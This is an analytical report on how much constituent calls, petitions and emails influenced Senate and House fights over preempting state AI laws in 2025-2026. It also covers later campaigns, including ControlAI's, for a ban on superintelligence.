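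The Senate normally receives 25 to 40 calls a minute, or 12,000 to 19,200 in an eight-hour day, which is about 120 to 190 per senator. If all 9,000 of Davis's contacts had been phone calls, they would have added 47 to 75 percent to a normal day's load, enough for staff to notice. That would still have been far below the peak of February 2025, when 9,000 calls would have reached the Senate in less than six minutes.

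Some of the contacts were probably not calls. Each person has two senators, so 3,000 people who contacted each of theirs once would have made 6,000 contacts. The other 3,000 must have been repeat calls or second messages by another route, such as an email or a social media post. On average, each senator received 90 contacts from at most 60 people.

A phone call about AI was also less likely to get attention on June 30 because the Senate was voting on the entire budget bill. In late May, the five leading topics on 5 Calls, none of them AI, together drew more than 10,000 calls a working day, and 18 of the 20 senators that users called most were Republicans, according to All Rise News. The app's founders expected calls to surge again when the Senate took up the bill. For many offices, 90 contacts about AI may have been a small part of the June 30 total.

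Other groups reported larger numbers, but in different units.

| Who counted | Number | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI, with Accountable Tech and Public Citizen | Over 25,000 | June 4 | Petitions signed in the first two weeks |
| Common Sense Media, ARI and others | Over 60,000 | June 17 | Petition signatures |
| Demand Progress | Over 100,000 | July 1 | People who warned Congress about "reckless AI policies" |
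| Davis | 9,000 | June 30 to July 1 | Contacts with senators, from 3,000 people |

The first two rows should not be added together, because the 60,000 probably include most of the 25,000. ARI announced the 25,000 in *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*, by MacKenzie, and Axios reported the figure the same day in *Nonprofits launch petition against AI moratorium* (2025). Two weeks later, Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025) listed ARI and both its partners among the organizers. ARI still gave the lower figure on the day of the vote, in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, also by MacKenzie.

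Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, reported the largest number of participants, 100,000, but used the loosest definition of participation. It counted people who had taken part in several campaigns about AI policy and did not say how many had written about the moratorium.

At least three other campaigns asked people to call but did not publish a total. Fight for the Future's *Stop the AI regulation moratorium* supplied a script and connected people directly to their lawmakers. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Urgent Americans call your senators and tell them you oppose*, told readers to call every day until the provision was removed, and listed numbers for Senate leaders, who did not represent most readers. On June 30, the Writers Guild of America East gave out the Capitol switchboard's number in an alert that appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others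 Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The Senate therefore almost certainly received more than 9,000 contacts about the moratorium, but the total is unknown.

### The case for Bannon's callers

Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists who were trying to track the shifting votes told Nguyen that the result was entirely due to Bannon and Davis. Many of these lobbyists had lobbied for the moratorium and had no reason to flatter either man, but this explanation suited them better than one that blamed their own side for drafting a poor compromise.

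Jason Van Beek, who runs government affairs at the Future of Life Institute, agreed that events had gone "basically" as Bannon and Davis described. The institute had signed the coalition's letter, so he was giving up some credit his own side could have claimed. But he supported his view by sending Nguyen a link to an episode of *War Room*, which makes him less useful as an independent witness.

The timing also suggests that Bannon and Davis influenced the outcome. On Monday morning both sides expected the compromise to pass, but Blackburn abandoned it that evening after *War Room* had attacked it for hours. Cruz said the deal could have "passed easily" if she had stayed, and he blamed "outside interests" for its collapse. Brown and O'Brien reported that his list of culprits included China, Governor Newsom and a teachers' union leader. He left out the Republican governors and attorneys general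 who had asked for the same outcome.

None of this evidence separates the effect of the calls from the effect of Bannon and Davis, who urged people to make them. Bannon spoke to Blackburn himself on Monday morning. By his account, he told her that his audience loved her and would make as many calls as she needed, and that she did not have to compromise. Davis offered her support if she left the deal and discussed strategy with Senate aides. The staffers and lobbyists may have been right about Bannon and Davis even if the 9,000 contacts made little difference.

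The order of events gives some reason to think so. A lobbyist had heard by 2 p.m. on Monday that Blackburn was likely to defect. If the contacts arrived at a steady rate from 8 a.m. that day to 4 a.m. on Tuesday, about 2,700, or 27 per senator, had come in by 2 p.m. The real number could be higher, since listeners may well have called in a rush during the morning show. But many of the contacts Davis counted must have come after Blackburn had started looking for a way out.

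The smallest treatment in Bergan and Cole's Michigan experiment was one call for every 4,100 residents of a state House district. Ninety-five contacts in Tennessee is about one for every 75,000 residents. If the share of constituents who call is what matters, the *War Room* drive was about 18 times weaker than that treatment.

The calls look more important as political cover. Blackburn had opposed the moratorium throughout June, then made a deal with a powerful committee chair, reportedly with Trump's blessing. A Republican who broke such a deal could expect trouble from Trump's supporters. Bannon's promise and the calls that followed showed her that some of Trump's most devoted supporters would be on her side. If so, a few dozen calls could have helped even if she learned nothing new about Tennessee from them.

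### Other reasons for Blackburn's change of position

After Nguyen's article appeared, Blackburn's spokeswoman, Audrey Cook, disputed Bannon's claim that he had persuaded the senator to leave the compromise. The denial carries limited weight because a senator's staff would be unlikely to concede that a talk-show host had changed her mind, but it is the only statement from someone who worked for Blackburn.

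Blackburn's own explanations were about the text and the people it affected. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) includes her statement that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most." She said it could let big technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". On the Senate floor, she added that she and Cruz had found no compromise that would protect governors, state legislators, attorneys general and worried House members.

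A week later, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, Blackburn (2025) again cited the governors and attorneys general but did not mention calls. This omission is more informative than Newsom's silence in his veto message, because Blackburn had done what the callers asked, and few politicians mind saying they listened to their constituents.

IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary by the privacy association's Washington director, attributes Blackburn's reversal to the coalition's letter. It says the letter alerted her to the "undue or disproportionate burden" wording, and that she abandoned the deal after Cruz refused to remove it. Axios' *Blackburn AI pause deal off* (2025) includes the same objection. Transformer credits both groups, reporting that advocates had passed LawAI's analysis to Senate leadership on Monday while Bannon and Davis were reportedly calling Blackburn's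 office.

The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session* gives another list, saying she left after an outcry from child safety advocates, Republican governors and many House Republicans. It does not credit *War Room*, although the outlet is conservative and its readers would probably have enjoyed a story about Bannon's influence.

Tennessee alone gave Blackburn several reasons to leave. Its governor had signed the letter of June 27, and its attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, had written the same day that revisions to the moratorium did not fix its broad definitions. Tennessee musicians stood to lose the ELVIS Act's protection. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) named her support for the state's AI laws and her long campaign for children's online safety as her main motives.

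Her later conduct supports that view. In June 2026, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026), Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a bill that would override some state AI laws. In return she wanted support for the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and age verification. If she had opposed the moratorium because of angry calls about preemption, she would have been less likely to offer some preemption a year later. She seems instead to have been willing to accept preemption in return for more than the compromise of June 2025 offered.

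The wording of the deal explains more of Blackburn's reversal than the calls do, although their effects are hard to separate because everyone told her the same thing on the same day. If Bannon had spent Monday on other parts of the budget bill, she would probably have left the deal anyway, because the flaw in the text would still have been public, over 130 groups would have pointed it out and Cruz would have refused to change it. Transformer's editor thinks that she would have stayed with the compromise if it had clearly protected the ELVIS Act and children's safety laws. Her record since then makes that likely, whatever was said on *War Room*.

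Transformer's editor bet that a moratorium limited to laws like SB 1047 would have passed, because most of the moratorium's opponents cared about children, artists and other immediate concerns. If so, groups worried about extreme risks from AI would have lost that vote even with the same number of callers, because they would have had fewer allies.

### The count in the Senate

Blackburn mattered because the vote was expected to be close. The Senate had 47 Democrats, counting the independents who caucus with them. Most had already publicly opposed the moratorium, and the rest were likely to follow. If all 100 senators voted, an amendment to remove it needed 51 votes, including at least four Republicans. A tie would defeat the amendment unless the vice president voted for it, which was unlikely.

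| Moment | Republicans reported against the moratorium | Likely votes to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, June 27 | Blackburn, Hawley, Johnson, Paul | 51 |
| Sunday, June 29, after the deal | Hawley, Johnson, Paul | 50 |
| Monday, about 8 p.m. | Blackburn, Hawley, Johnson, Paul | 51 |
| Monday, by about 10 p.m. | Blackburn, Collins, Hawley, Johnson, Paul | 52 |

It is uncertain whether Johnson should be counted among the opponents. The Hill wrote after the deal that it was unclear whether the terms had satisfied him or Hawley. Nguyen leaves Johnson out and describes the Senate as deadlocked at 50–50 when Blackburn returned, which makes Collins the 51st vote. With or without Johnson, the opponents lacked a majority after the deal and had one by the time Collins joined them.

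Blackburn was probably the pivotal legislator. If Collins had signed on regardless, she, Hawley, Johnson, Paul and the Democrats would have had 51 votes without Blackburn. But Collins acted only after Blackburn had filed her amendment, and Nguyen describes the decision as a shock. Blackburn's exit also ended the only version of the moratorium that seemed able to pass, and gave doubtful Republicans an amendment from a fellow Republican to support. No published account connects Collins's choice to phone calls.

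Trump could still have changed the result. Cruz said that the president had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" in private on Monday night. Supporters hoped that he would repeat it in public, and there was a rumor that he would do so at 1 a.m. But Davis told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump directly and advised him to stay neutral (*How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, 2025).

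Trump said nothing. Davis's texts may be part of the reason, but Trump also had a strong motive of his own, because he wanted to sign the budget bill by July 4 and the moratorium was making that harder. The Washington Times (2025) reported that party leaders spent the night looking for 50 votes for the whole bill. Greene had threatened to vote against it if it came back to the House with the moratorium included. Whatever their effect, Davis's texts were private lobbying by a well-connected lawyer who had access to the president that few constituents have.

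The outcome was settled well before the roll call. Nguyen judged the moratorium probably dead once Collins joined Blackburn on Monday evening. Woolf reported in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan advocacy group, placed its defeat at about 1 a.m., when "everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there." The two accounts are consistent if opponents had a majority by 10 p.m. and supporters spent the next three hours hoping that Trump would break up that majority.

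### Why 99 senators voted the same way

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to the official record reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). Nguyen took the margin as a blatant demonstration of the political power of Trump's populist supporters. But the moratorium had already lost by 4 a.m., so the roll call mainly showed how many senators were willing to back it once it had no chance of passing.

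Cruz tried to avoid a roll call. He suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted, but she asked for a recorded vote, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Cruz acknowledged that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter," a remark quoted from The Hill in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. That reluctance suggests that the 99–1 vote may have overstated how much senators agreed.

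The real division was probably much closer than the vote. The Texas Tribune, PYMNTS and Nguyen together name eight Republicans who opposed the provision or had doubts about it: Banks, Blackburn, Collins, Cornyn, Curtis, Hawley, Johnson and Paul. If just those eight had joined the 47 Democrats, the result would have been 55–45. Other Republicans may have had private doubts, especially those whose governors had signed the letter of June 27. But several of the other 44 Republicans who voted to remove the moratorium had wanted it, including Cruz.

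Senators who had supported the moratorium had good reasons to vote for its removal once it was certain to fail. Voting to keep it could no longer save it, and future opponents could have used that vote in advertisements accusing them of protecting technology companies from child safety laws. Trump had made no statement, so no one could claim to be following him. Removing the moratorium also made the budget bill easier to pass, because some conservatives were uncomfortable voting for the bill with it included. By then the Senate had held at least 45 votes in its overnight session, and Blackburn's amendment was the only one it had adopted.

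Cruz had another reason to accept defeat quickly. A close loss would have put dozens of Republicans on record for a plan that most of their voters disliked, and he would need those colleagues if he tried again. With senators voting together, the result showed little about who might support a revised version. Cruz urged the Senate to remove the provision he had written, though he did not give this as his reason.

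Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium. He had announced two days earlier that he would not seek reelection, and said that retiring gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes as I see fit." He also opposed the wider budget bill, so he had no need to make it easier to pass.

Supporters of the moratorium kept pursuing the idea after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it. Guthrie said that same week that he would look for another way to override state AI laws, and before the end of the year Republican leaders were trying to do so through the annual defense bill.

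## Later attempts to override state AI laws, November 2025 to 2026

In November 2025 Republican leaders tried to attach preemption of state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual military policy bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, so members often attach proposals that would struggle to pass on their own. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, led the effort, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Both chambers had already passed versions of the bill without preemption. Scalise had not released any text or said how long his ban would last, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Last Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*.

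President Trump, who had stayed publicly silent on the night of the July vote, backed the plan on November 18. He wrote that lawmakers should "put it in the NDAA" or pass it as a separate bill, according to NDTV's *Overregulation Threatening AI*. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state rules.

By then the Armed Services committees were negotiating a compromise between the two versions. Each chamber normally votes on such a text as a whole, so opponents had to keep the provision out of the compromise and could not count on removing it later with an amendment like Blackburn's.

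They succeeded within two weeks. On December 2 Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption and that Republicans were looking at other places, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The bill text that lawmakers released on December 7 did not include preemption, StateScoop reported.

### Calls without a count

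Campaigners against preemption scheduled an hour-long calling session each day from November 19 to 21. They gave participants a sample script, a template email for their own members of Congress and a list of offices on the two Armed Services committees, which controlled the text. Most people working through the list were calling offices that did not represent them, and an office that checks addresses has little reason to tally those calls. A commenter on the online announcement also shared a tool for emailing 244 congressional staff at once, most of whom would have worked for members from other districts or states.

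Other groups took the usual approach of asking people to contact their own members of Congress. 5 Calls connected users to their two senators and their representative, and *Stop Congress from deregulating AI*, an Action Network letter tool, sent messages to all three. Issue One, which campaigns on money in politics and technology, emailed supporters asking them to write to their senators. Issue One and the letter tool's sponsors both said that public pressure had stopped the moratorium in July and could do so again.

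None of these campaigns seems to have published a count of calls, emails or letters about the defense bill. The Change.org petition *Protect state AI safety laws from federal interference* (2025), started on December 15 after the defense bill was settled, shows one supporter, the smallest figure from the period.

Even a full count of calls would have needed dates to show whether they could have helped stop the plan, because 5 Calls kept asking people to call after telling them that the plan did "not look likely to proceed". Calls made that late may have discouraged another attempt, but they could hardly have caused the first one to fail.

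Opposition from organizations and officials is better documented. More than 250 groups signed a letter to Congress on November 19, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) described a letter from state attorneys general of both parties. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* reported objections from over 290 state lawmakers, compared with 260 in June.

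### How November differed from July

Advocates credited different groups with the second defeat. Mike Davis of the Article III Project said that his group and Steve Bannon's *War Room* had helped stop both attempts, according to South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs*. ARI's president, Brad Carson, credited parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders, workers and voters in a statement that MacKenzie included in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*. All of them may have helped, but neither man offered evidence to separate one group's effect from another's.

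Trump's support makes the result more impressive in one way, because in November Republicans could no longer oppose the moratorium without publicly defying the president, as they could in July. If constituents' calls give legislators political cover, the calls should have been more useful the second time. But nobody had to vote, so a Republican on a defense committee could object in private that AI rules had no place in a military bill, without needing constituents' calls to justify it. The reported resistance did come from those committees, whose members have their own reasons to keep unrelated disputes out of a bill they need to pass.

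The lack of a roll call also makes the effect of constituent contact harder to trace. In July, one senator switched, and both the hour by which she had done so and the rough number of calls before then are known. No pivotal legislator is known for the defense bill, so it is unclear which legislator's calls would be worth counting.

The Senate's rules may have mattered more than either. Unlike the budget bill, the defense bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the 53 Republicans needed at least seven Democrats, and more if Hawley or Paul withheld their votes. On November 20, Markey and Warren (2025), two Democratic senators, reminded colleagues that their party had "direct control" over the outcome and asked them to oppose the entire defense bill if it contained the moratorium. In the House, the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted by a supermajority to oppose any such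 language. By including the moratorium, Republican leaders would have risked a bill they had to pass for a provision that had already failed once.

The state lawmakers who signed the letter would have lost some of their own power to legislate, and many of them know their members of Congress personally. Their objection would probably have had some influence on Congress even without the phone calls.

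The defense bill is therefore weaker evidence for the influence of calls than the July vote, although the callers got the result they wanted both times. Public contact may have helped mostly through the 99–1 vote in July, which Markey and Warren, the Progressive Caucus and the letter tool's sponsors all cited in November.

### An order that needed no vote

A draft executive order against state AI laws already existed in November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says He’ll Sign Executive Order Curbing State AI Rules* (2025). Republican leaders had reportedly asked Trump to hold off while they tried to override the laws through the defense bill. He signed the order on December 11, four days after the bill's text came out.

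Executive Order 14365 required the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from federal broadband money not spent on building networks. Calls to Congress could not block the order because Congress had no vote on it. Congress could have passed a law to undo it, but Trump could have vetoed that law.

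The order could not cancel a state law by itself, however. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that the president has no authority to do so. In an early 2026 petition, *Block Trump’s AI safety ban*, Demand Progress told signers that Trump still needed Congress to make his policy legally binding. The petition shows no signature count.

Much of the pressure then moved to the states. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to give people notice. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have weakened the law without winning in court, though the timing doesn't prove that Colorado acted because of them. Other states were increasingly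 regulating AI six months after the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). A resident who wanted to protect a state law in 2026 may have had more reason to call a governor or state legislator than a U.S. senator.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also voted 2–0 on July 1 to seek comments on a draft policy statement. Under the draft, federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. The Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to take comments on policy statements, so the commission can adopt the text without responding to the comments. As of late November, the statement was still a proposal.

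### Preemption in return for safeguards

The White House went back to Congress on March 20, 2026, to ask for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported that Republicans were divided over children's online safety, copyright and data centers. That month Senator Blackburn, whose defection had ended the July compromise, released a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which combined preemption with new federal duties. Supporters said it would hold AI developers to a duty of care, require creators' consent before companies train models on their work, and include the Kids Online Safety Act.

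The Article III Project supported it and praised Blackburn for working with Sacks, whose preemption plans the group had fought twice in 2025. Davis had already said on *War Room* that "We'll stop it again" if a federal law did not protect the "four Cs": children, conservatives, communities and creators.

ARI also appears among the supporters in Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), as does Encode AI, which had sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice. Carson praised the draft's attention to families and workers without mentioning preemption, and Encode's statement was only about national security, so their support for the draft does not necessarily extend to preemption. Davis, however, explicitly welcomed overriding what he called unlawful state overreach.

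### What happens when organizers accept a deal

Davis's threat shows how a call campaign can continue to have influence after the calls end. If Republican leaders believe that *War Room* can fill senators' voicemail again, they have a reason to negotiate with him first. That would mean the 3,000 people who contacted the Senate in July 2025 helped win safeguards in a later bill. This is plausible, but supporters of preemption also needed Democratic votes in the Senate, which was reason enough to offer safeguards.

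The callers are not part of the negotiation. They had simply asked senators to remove a ban. Whether a long bill gives enough in return for preemption is a matter of judgment, and someone who trusted Davis on the ban may disagree with him on the bill. Congressional offices can't tell from old tallies whether a caller logged as "against preemption" in 2025 opposes any federal override or would accept one that came with rules to protect children. The Article III Project does not appear to have published a count of calls in favor of Blackburn's draft, so there is no way to tell how many of its callers also support the draft.

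It was even harder to infer the position of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) from its contact figures. In 2026, as the midterm campaign began, ARI joined Demand Progress and Public Citizen in a petition asking the House Democratic AI Commission, which was helping to set the party's AI policy, to oppose preemption. ARI's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption* reported over 25,000 petitions, including over 3,000 from the districts of the three co-chairs, Josh Gottheimer, Valerie Foushee and Ted Lieu. The total was already that high when the groups announced the effort, so it may include names they had collected earlier.

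The district figure is more useful than the total, because it ties signers to particular legislators. If signers had been spread evenly over the country's 435 House districts, three districts would have supplied

25,000 × 3 ÷ 435 ≈ 170

The actual number was more than 17 times that, so the groups must have recruited heavily in those three places. There were about 1,000 signers per district, or one for every 760 residents. That is a higher rate than in the lightest treatment in Bergan and Cole's Michigan experiment, though signing takes much less effort than calling. ARI did not report how the co-chairs responded.

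The three partners also differed on what they would accept. Public Citizen's J.B. Branch wrote that Congress should preempt the states "under no circumstances", which rules out Blackburn's bargain as well as a plain ban. The July 2025 alliance did not have to resolve this difference because every member could oppose a moratorium that offered nothing in return. When a bill does offer something in return, groups can send callers to the same office with opposite requests.

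### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the next bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years and required audits of the largest developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That was too fast for calls about the draft to have had much effect, although earlier campaigns may have shaped Democrats' views.

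Organized opposition followed but was smaller than in November. Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) described a letter from legislators in 42 states, and Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) announced a second letter two days later. The safeguards in the draft may have kept some earlier opponents from signing, or the organizers may have had less time. Again, there seems to be no published count of constituents who called or wrote.

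In July the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, after seven weeks of what a release on Capitol Releases called stakeholder feedback. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate companies that use AI. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the changes but objected that preemption would begin at once, while the federal audit system would take years to build. The revised ban would also be permanent, unlike the broader one in the earlier bill.

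In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who had supported the first draft, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with the improvements but didn't mention constituents. As with California's working group, specific proposals produced visible results without a recorded surge of calls.

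Senators were negotiating separately. According to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their September draft would have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. By the end of November, Congress had passed no preemption law, and Democrats were due to take control of the House in January.

On November 19 Trahan proposed turning the FRONTIER Act's preemption into a floor, so that it would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were seven days, for example, New York's 72-hour rule would remain in force but California's general 15-day rule would not. Laws are harder to compare when a state's is stricter in one respect and looser in another, and Broadband Breakfast noted that it is unclear who would decide.

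A federal floor would also be awkward for the people still making calls, because anyone using the 5 Calls script, read literally, would be opposing even a floor that leaves the strictest state laws in place.

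## Petitions and calls for a ban on superintelligence, October 2025 to December 2026

People who want to ban superintelligence have a harder task than opponents of preemption, who only had to stop a bill. A ban would require both chambers of Congress to pass a new law and the president to sign it. Superintelligence is AI that would far outperform people at essentially every mental task. Nobody has built it, but several leading companies say they are trying to. An open letter calling for a ban came out in October 2025, and within a year Congress had a bill that would impose one, though it is unclear whether the people who signed, wrote and called had much to do with it.

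### The Statement and its signers

The Future of Life Institute released its one-sentence open letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on October 22, 2025. The letter calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. It names no legislature or enforcement body and gives no test for either condition. The institute had earlier asked for outside audits in SB 1047.

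The launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin 2026), listed the first signers, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, also signed, as did Steve Bannon, whose *War Room* audience had called senators about the moratorium that summer. The institute's website now dates the release to March 2026, which is five months too late.

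The signers had different aims. Stuart Russell, another prominent AI researcher, said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary. Both could sign because the statement leaves open whether its conditions will ever be met, but they might well disagree about a bill.

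### How many people signed

| Date | Signatures |
|---|---|
| October 22, 2025, evening | Over 15,000 |
| Within weeks | Over 50,000 |
| About October 31, 2025 | Almost 65,000 |
| Website copy stored July 26, 2026 | 71,390 |

The first and third figures come from Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter whose headline rounds up from "almost 65,000". The newsletter is undated, but it mentions a November 21 deadline that was three weeks away. The second figure comes from the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

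These figures suggest that about 50,000 people signed in the nine days after launch and only about 6,400 in the nine months after that. Even 6,400 may be too high, because the 71,390 total includes 5,000 signatures from a parallel petition by Ekō, an online campaign group. If the institute added those after October, only about 1,400 people had signed on its own site since. But the website copy is weak evidence that signing had stalled, because a stored page can display a counter that is months old, and 71,390 may be the total for an earlier date. The copy also predates the warnings of September 2026, which probably brought in more signers. The safest conclusion is that there were at least 71,390 signatures by late July. No later total seems to be on record.

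A legislator can learn little from the total. Signers come from many countries and choose themselves, and the institute does not publish them by district. If every one of them were American and they were spread evenly, each House district would have

71,390 ÷ 435 ≈ 164

or about one for every 4,600 residents. That is close to the lightest treatment in Bergan and Cole's Michigan experiment, but in Michigan each constituent spoke to the legislator's office, which signing the Statement does not involve.

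In an earlier open letter, in March 2023, the institute asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading lab stopped. Because the letter specified a period, its failure was clear. The Statement has at least twice as many signatures but sets no deadline, which makes it harder to check whether its demand has been met.

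The institute's poll, released with the Statement, is better evidence of what Americans think. Hardin reported that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, restated that last figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95 percent includes everyone who did not choose the status quo, even people with no opinion, so 64 percent is the fairer number to cite.

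Dean Ball, who had helped write the White House's AI Action Plan, objected on X that the Statement gave no details of how a moratorium would work and that one would be very difficult to carry out. According to the Center for AI Safety, the blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus motivates people to develop the details. The institute itself wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. On this view, an elected official who is privately worried can see that admirals, pastors and Nobel laureates are worried too, and knows that colleagues can see the same list. This is a reasonable defense of open letters, but it depends on a few hundred well-known names, and the other 71,000 signatures add little to it.

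### ControlAI's emails and briefings

ControlAI is a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its website helps people email their representatives, and its staff ask to meet the same representatives. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the British side of this work, which began in September 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. The staff wrote to politicians they had never met, explained in a meeting why experts fear that AI could cause human extinction, and asked each politician to support a short public statement. They later returned to discuss policies, including a prohibition.

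The statement describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security and calls for the government to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems. It does not call for a ban, so a British politician who signed it did not endorse one by signing.

*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counts over 160,000 messages sent by over 30,000 people to British and American lawmakers by January 2026. That is about five messages each, which fits Americans writing to both senators and their representative more than once. By June 2026 the total was over 195,000, according to ControlAI's page on its American work. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, gives separate figures for Britain. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that ControlAI staff helped found, and they declare the conflict of interest.

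| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from constituents | Over 10,000 | Most of the 160,000 |
| Staff working on legislators | About 3 | About 1.2 |
| Briefings | Over 160 meetings | 18 members of Congress, and staff in over 90 offices |
| Legislators who signed | 125 by May 5, 2026 | No published count |

Americans sent perhaps 15 times as many messages as Britons, but only Britain has a published count of legislators who signed. These figures are a poor basis for comparing the two methods because ControlAI started later in the United States and had fewer people there. But the British figures allow a rough test of what the emails achieved.

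lgonza estimates that they directly led to only 5 to 10 of the 125 signatures, or 4 to 8 percent. That works out to at least 1,000 emails for each legislator gained. Briefings did much better: about 48.5 percent of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. ControlAI's front page is more generous to the emails. According to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the lawmakers support the campaign "in part, because they have received thousands of messages from people like you". Since that line sits near a button inviting visitors to write, lgonza's estimate is more believable, though its authors also favor ControlAI's briefings and ask donors to fund more of them.

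The list of signers supports the same conclusion. Of the 125, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the House of Lords. Members of the Lords have no constituents, so emails from constituents could have influenced these roughly 46 signers only indirectly, through a colleague.

The emails may have helped indirectly by making some members more willing to accept a meeting, an effect that a count of direct conversions would miss. García Martínez wrote that support grew steadily until 40 or 50 politicians had signed and then faster, because supporters introduced their colleagues and more constituents were writing in. By this account, other politicians' names mattered more to a hesitant politician than anyone else's.

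In February 2026 García Martínez said the message was spreading "faster and faster". Later counts do not show this. The count was 125 in early May, and Fortune (2026) and ControlAI's site still put it at more than 125 in late July and August. Either growth had slowed sharply or ControlAI had stopped updating the number.

British campaigns with far more letter-writers have achieved more. In 2005 Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, which got around 200,000 people to write to their members of Parliament about a climate law. Over three and a half years, 412 members signed a motion of support, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. lgonza notes that signing such a motion commits a member to little, and that most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem. The example still suggests that 10,000 emails are too few to judge what constituents' letters could achieve.

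The approximately 150,000 messages in the United States by January 2026 would average 280 for each of the 535 voting members of Congress, or roughly five a week over the 14 months the report covers. House offices were already getting at least 1,000 contacts a week in 2013. Even if most of the messages came in a few bursts, few offices would have had reason to list superintelligence among their top issues.

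### Calls and petitions after Coxon's warning

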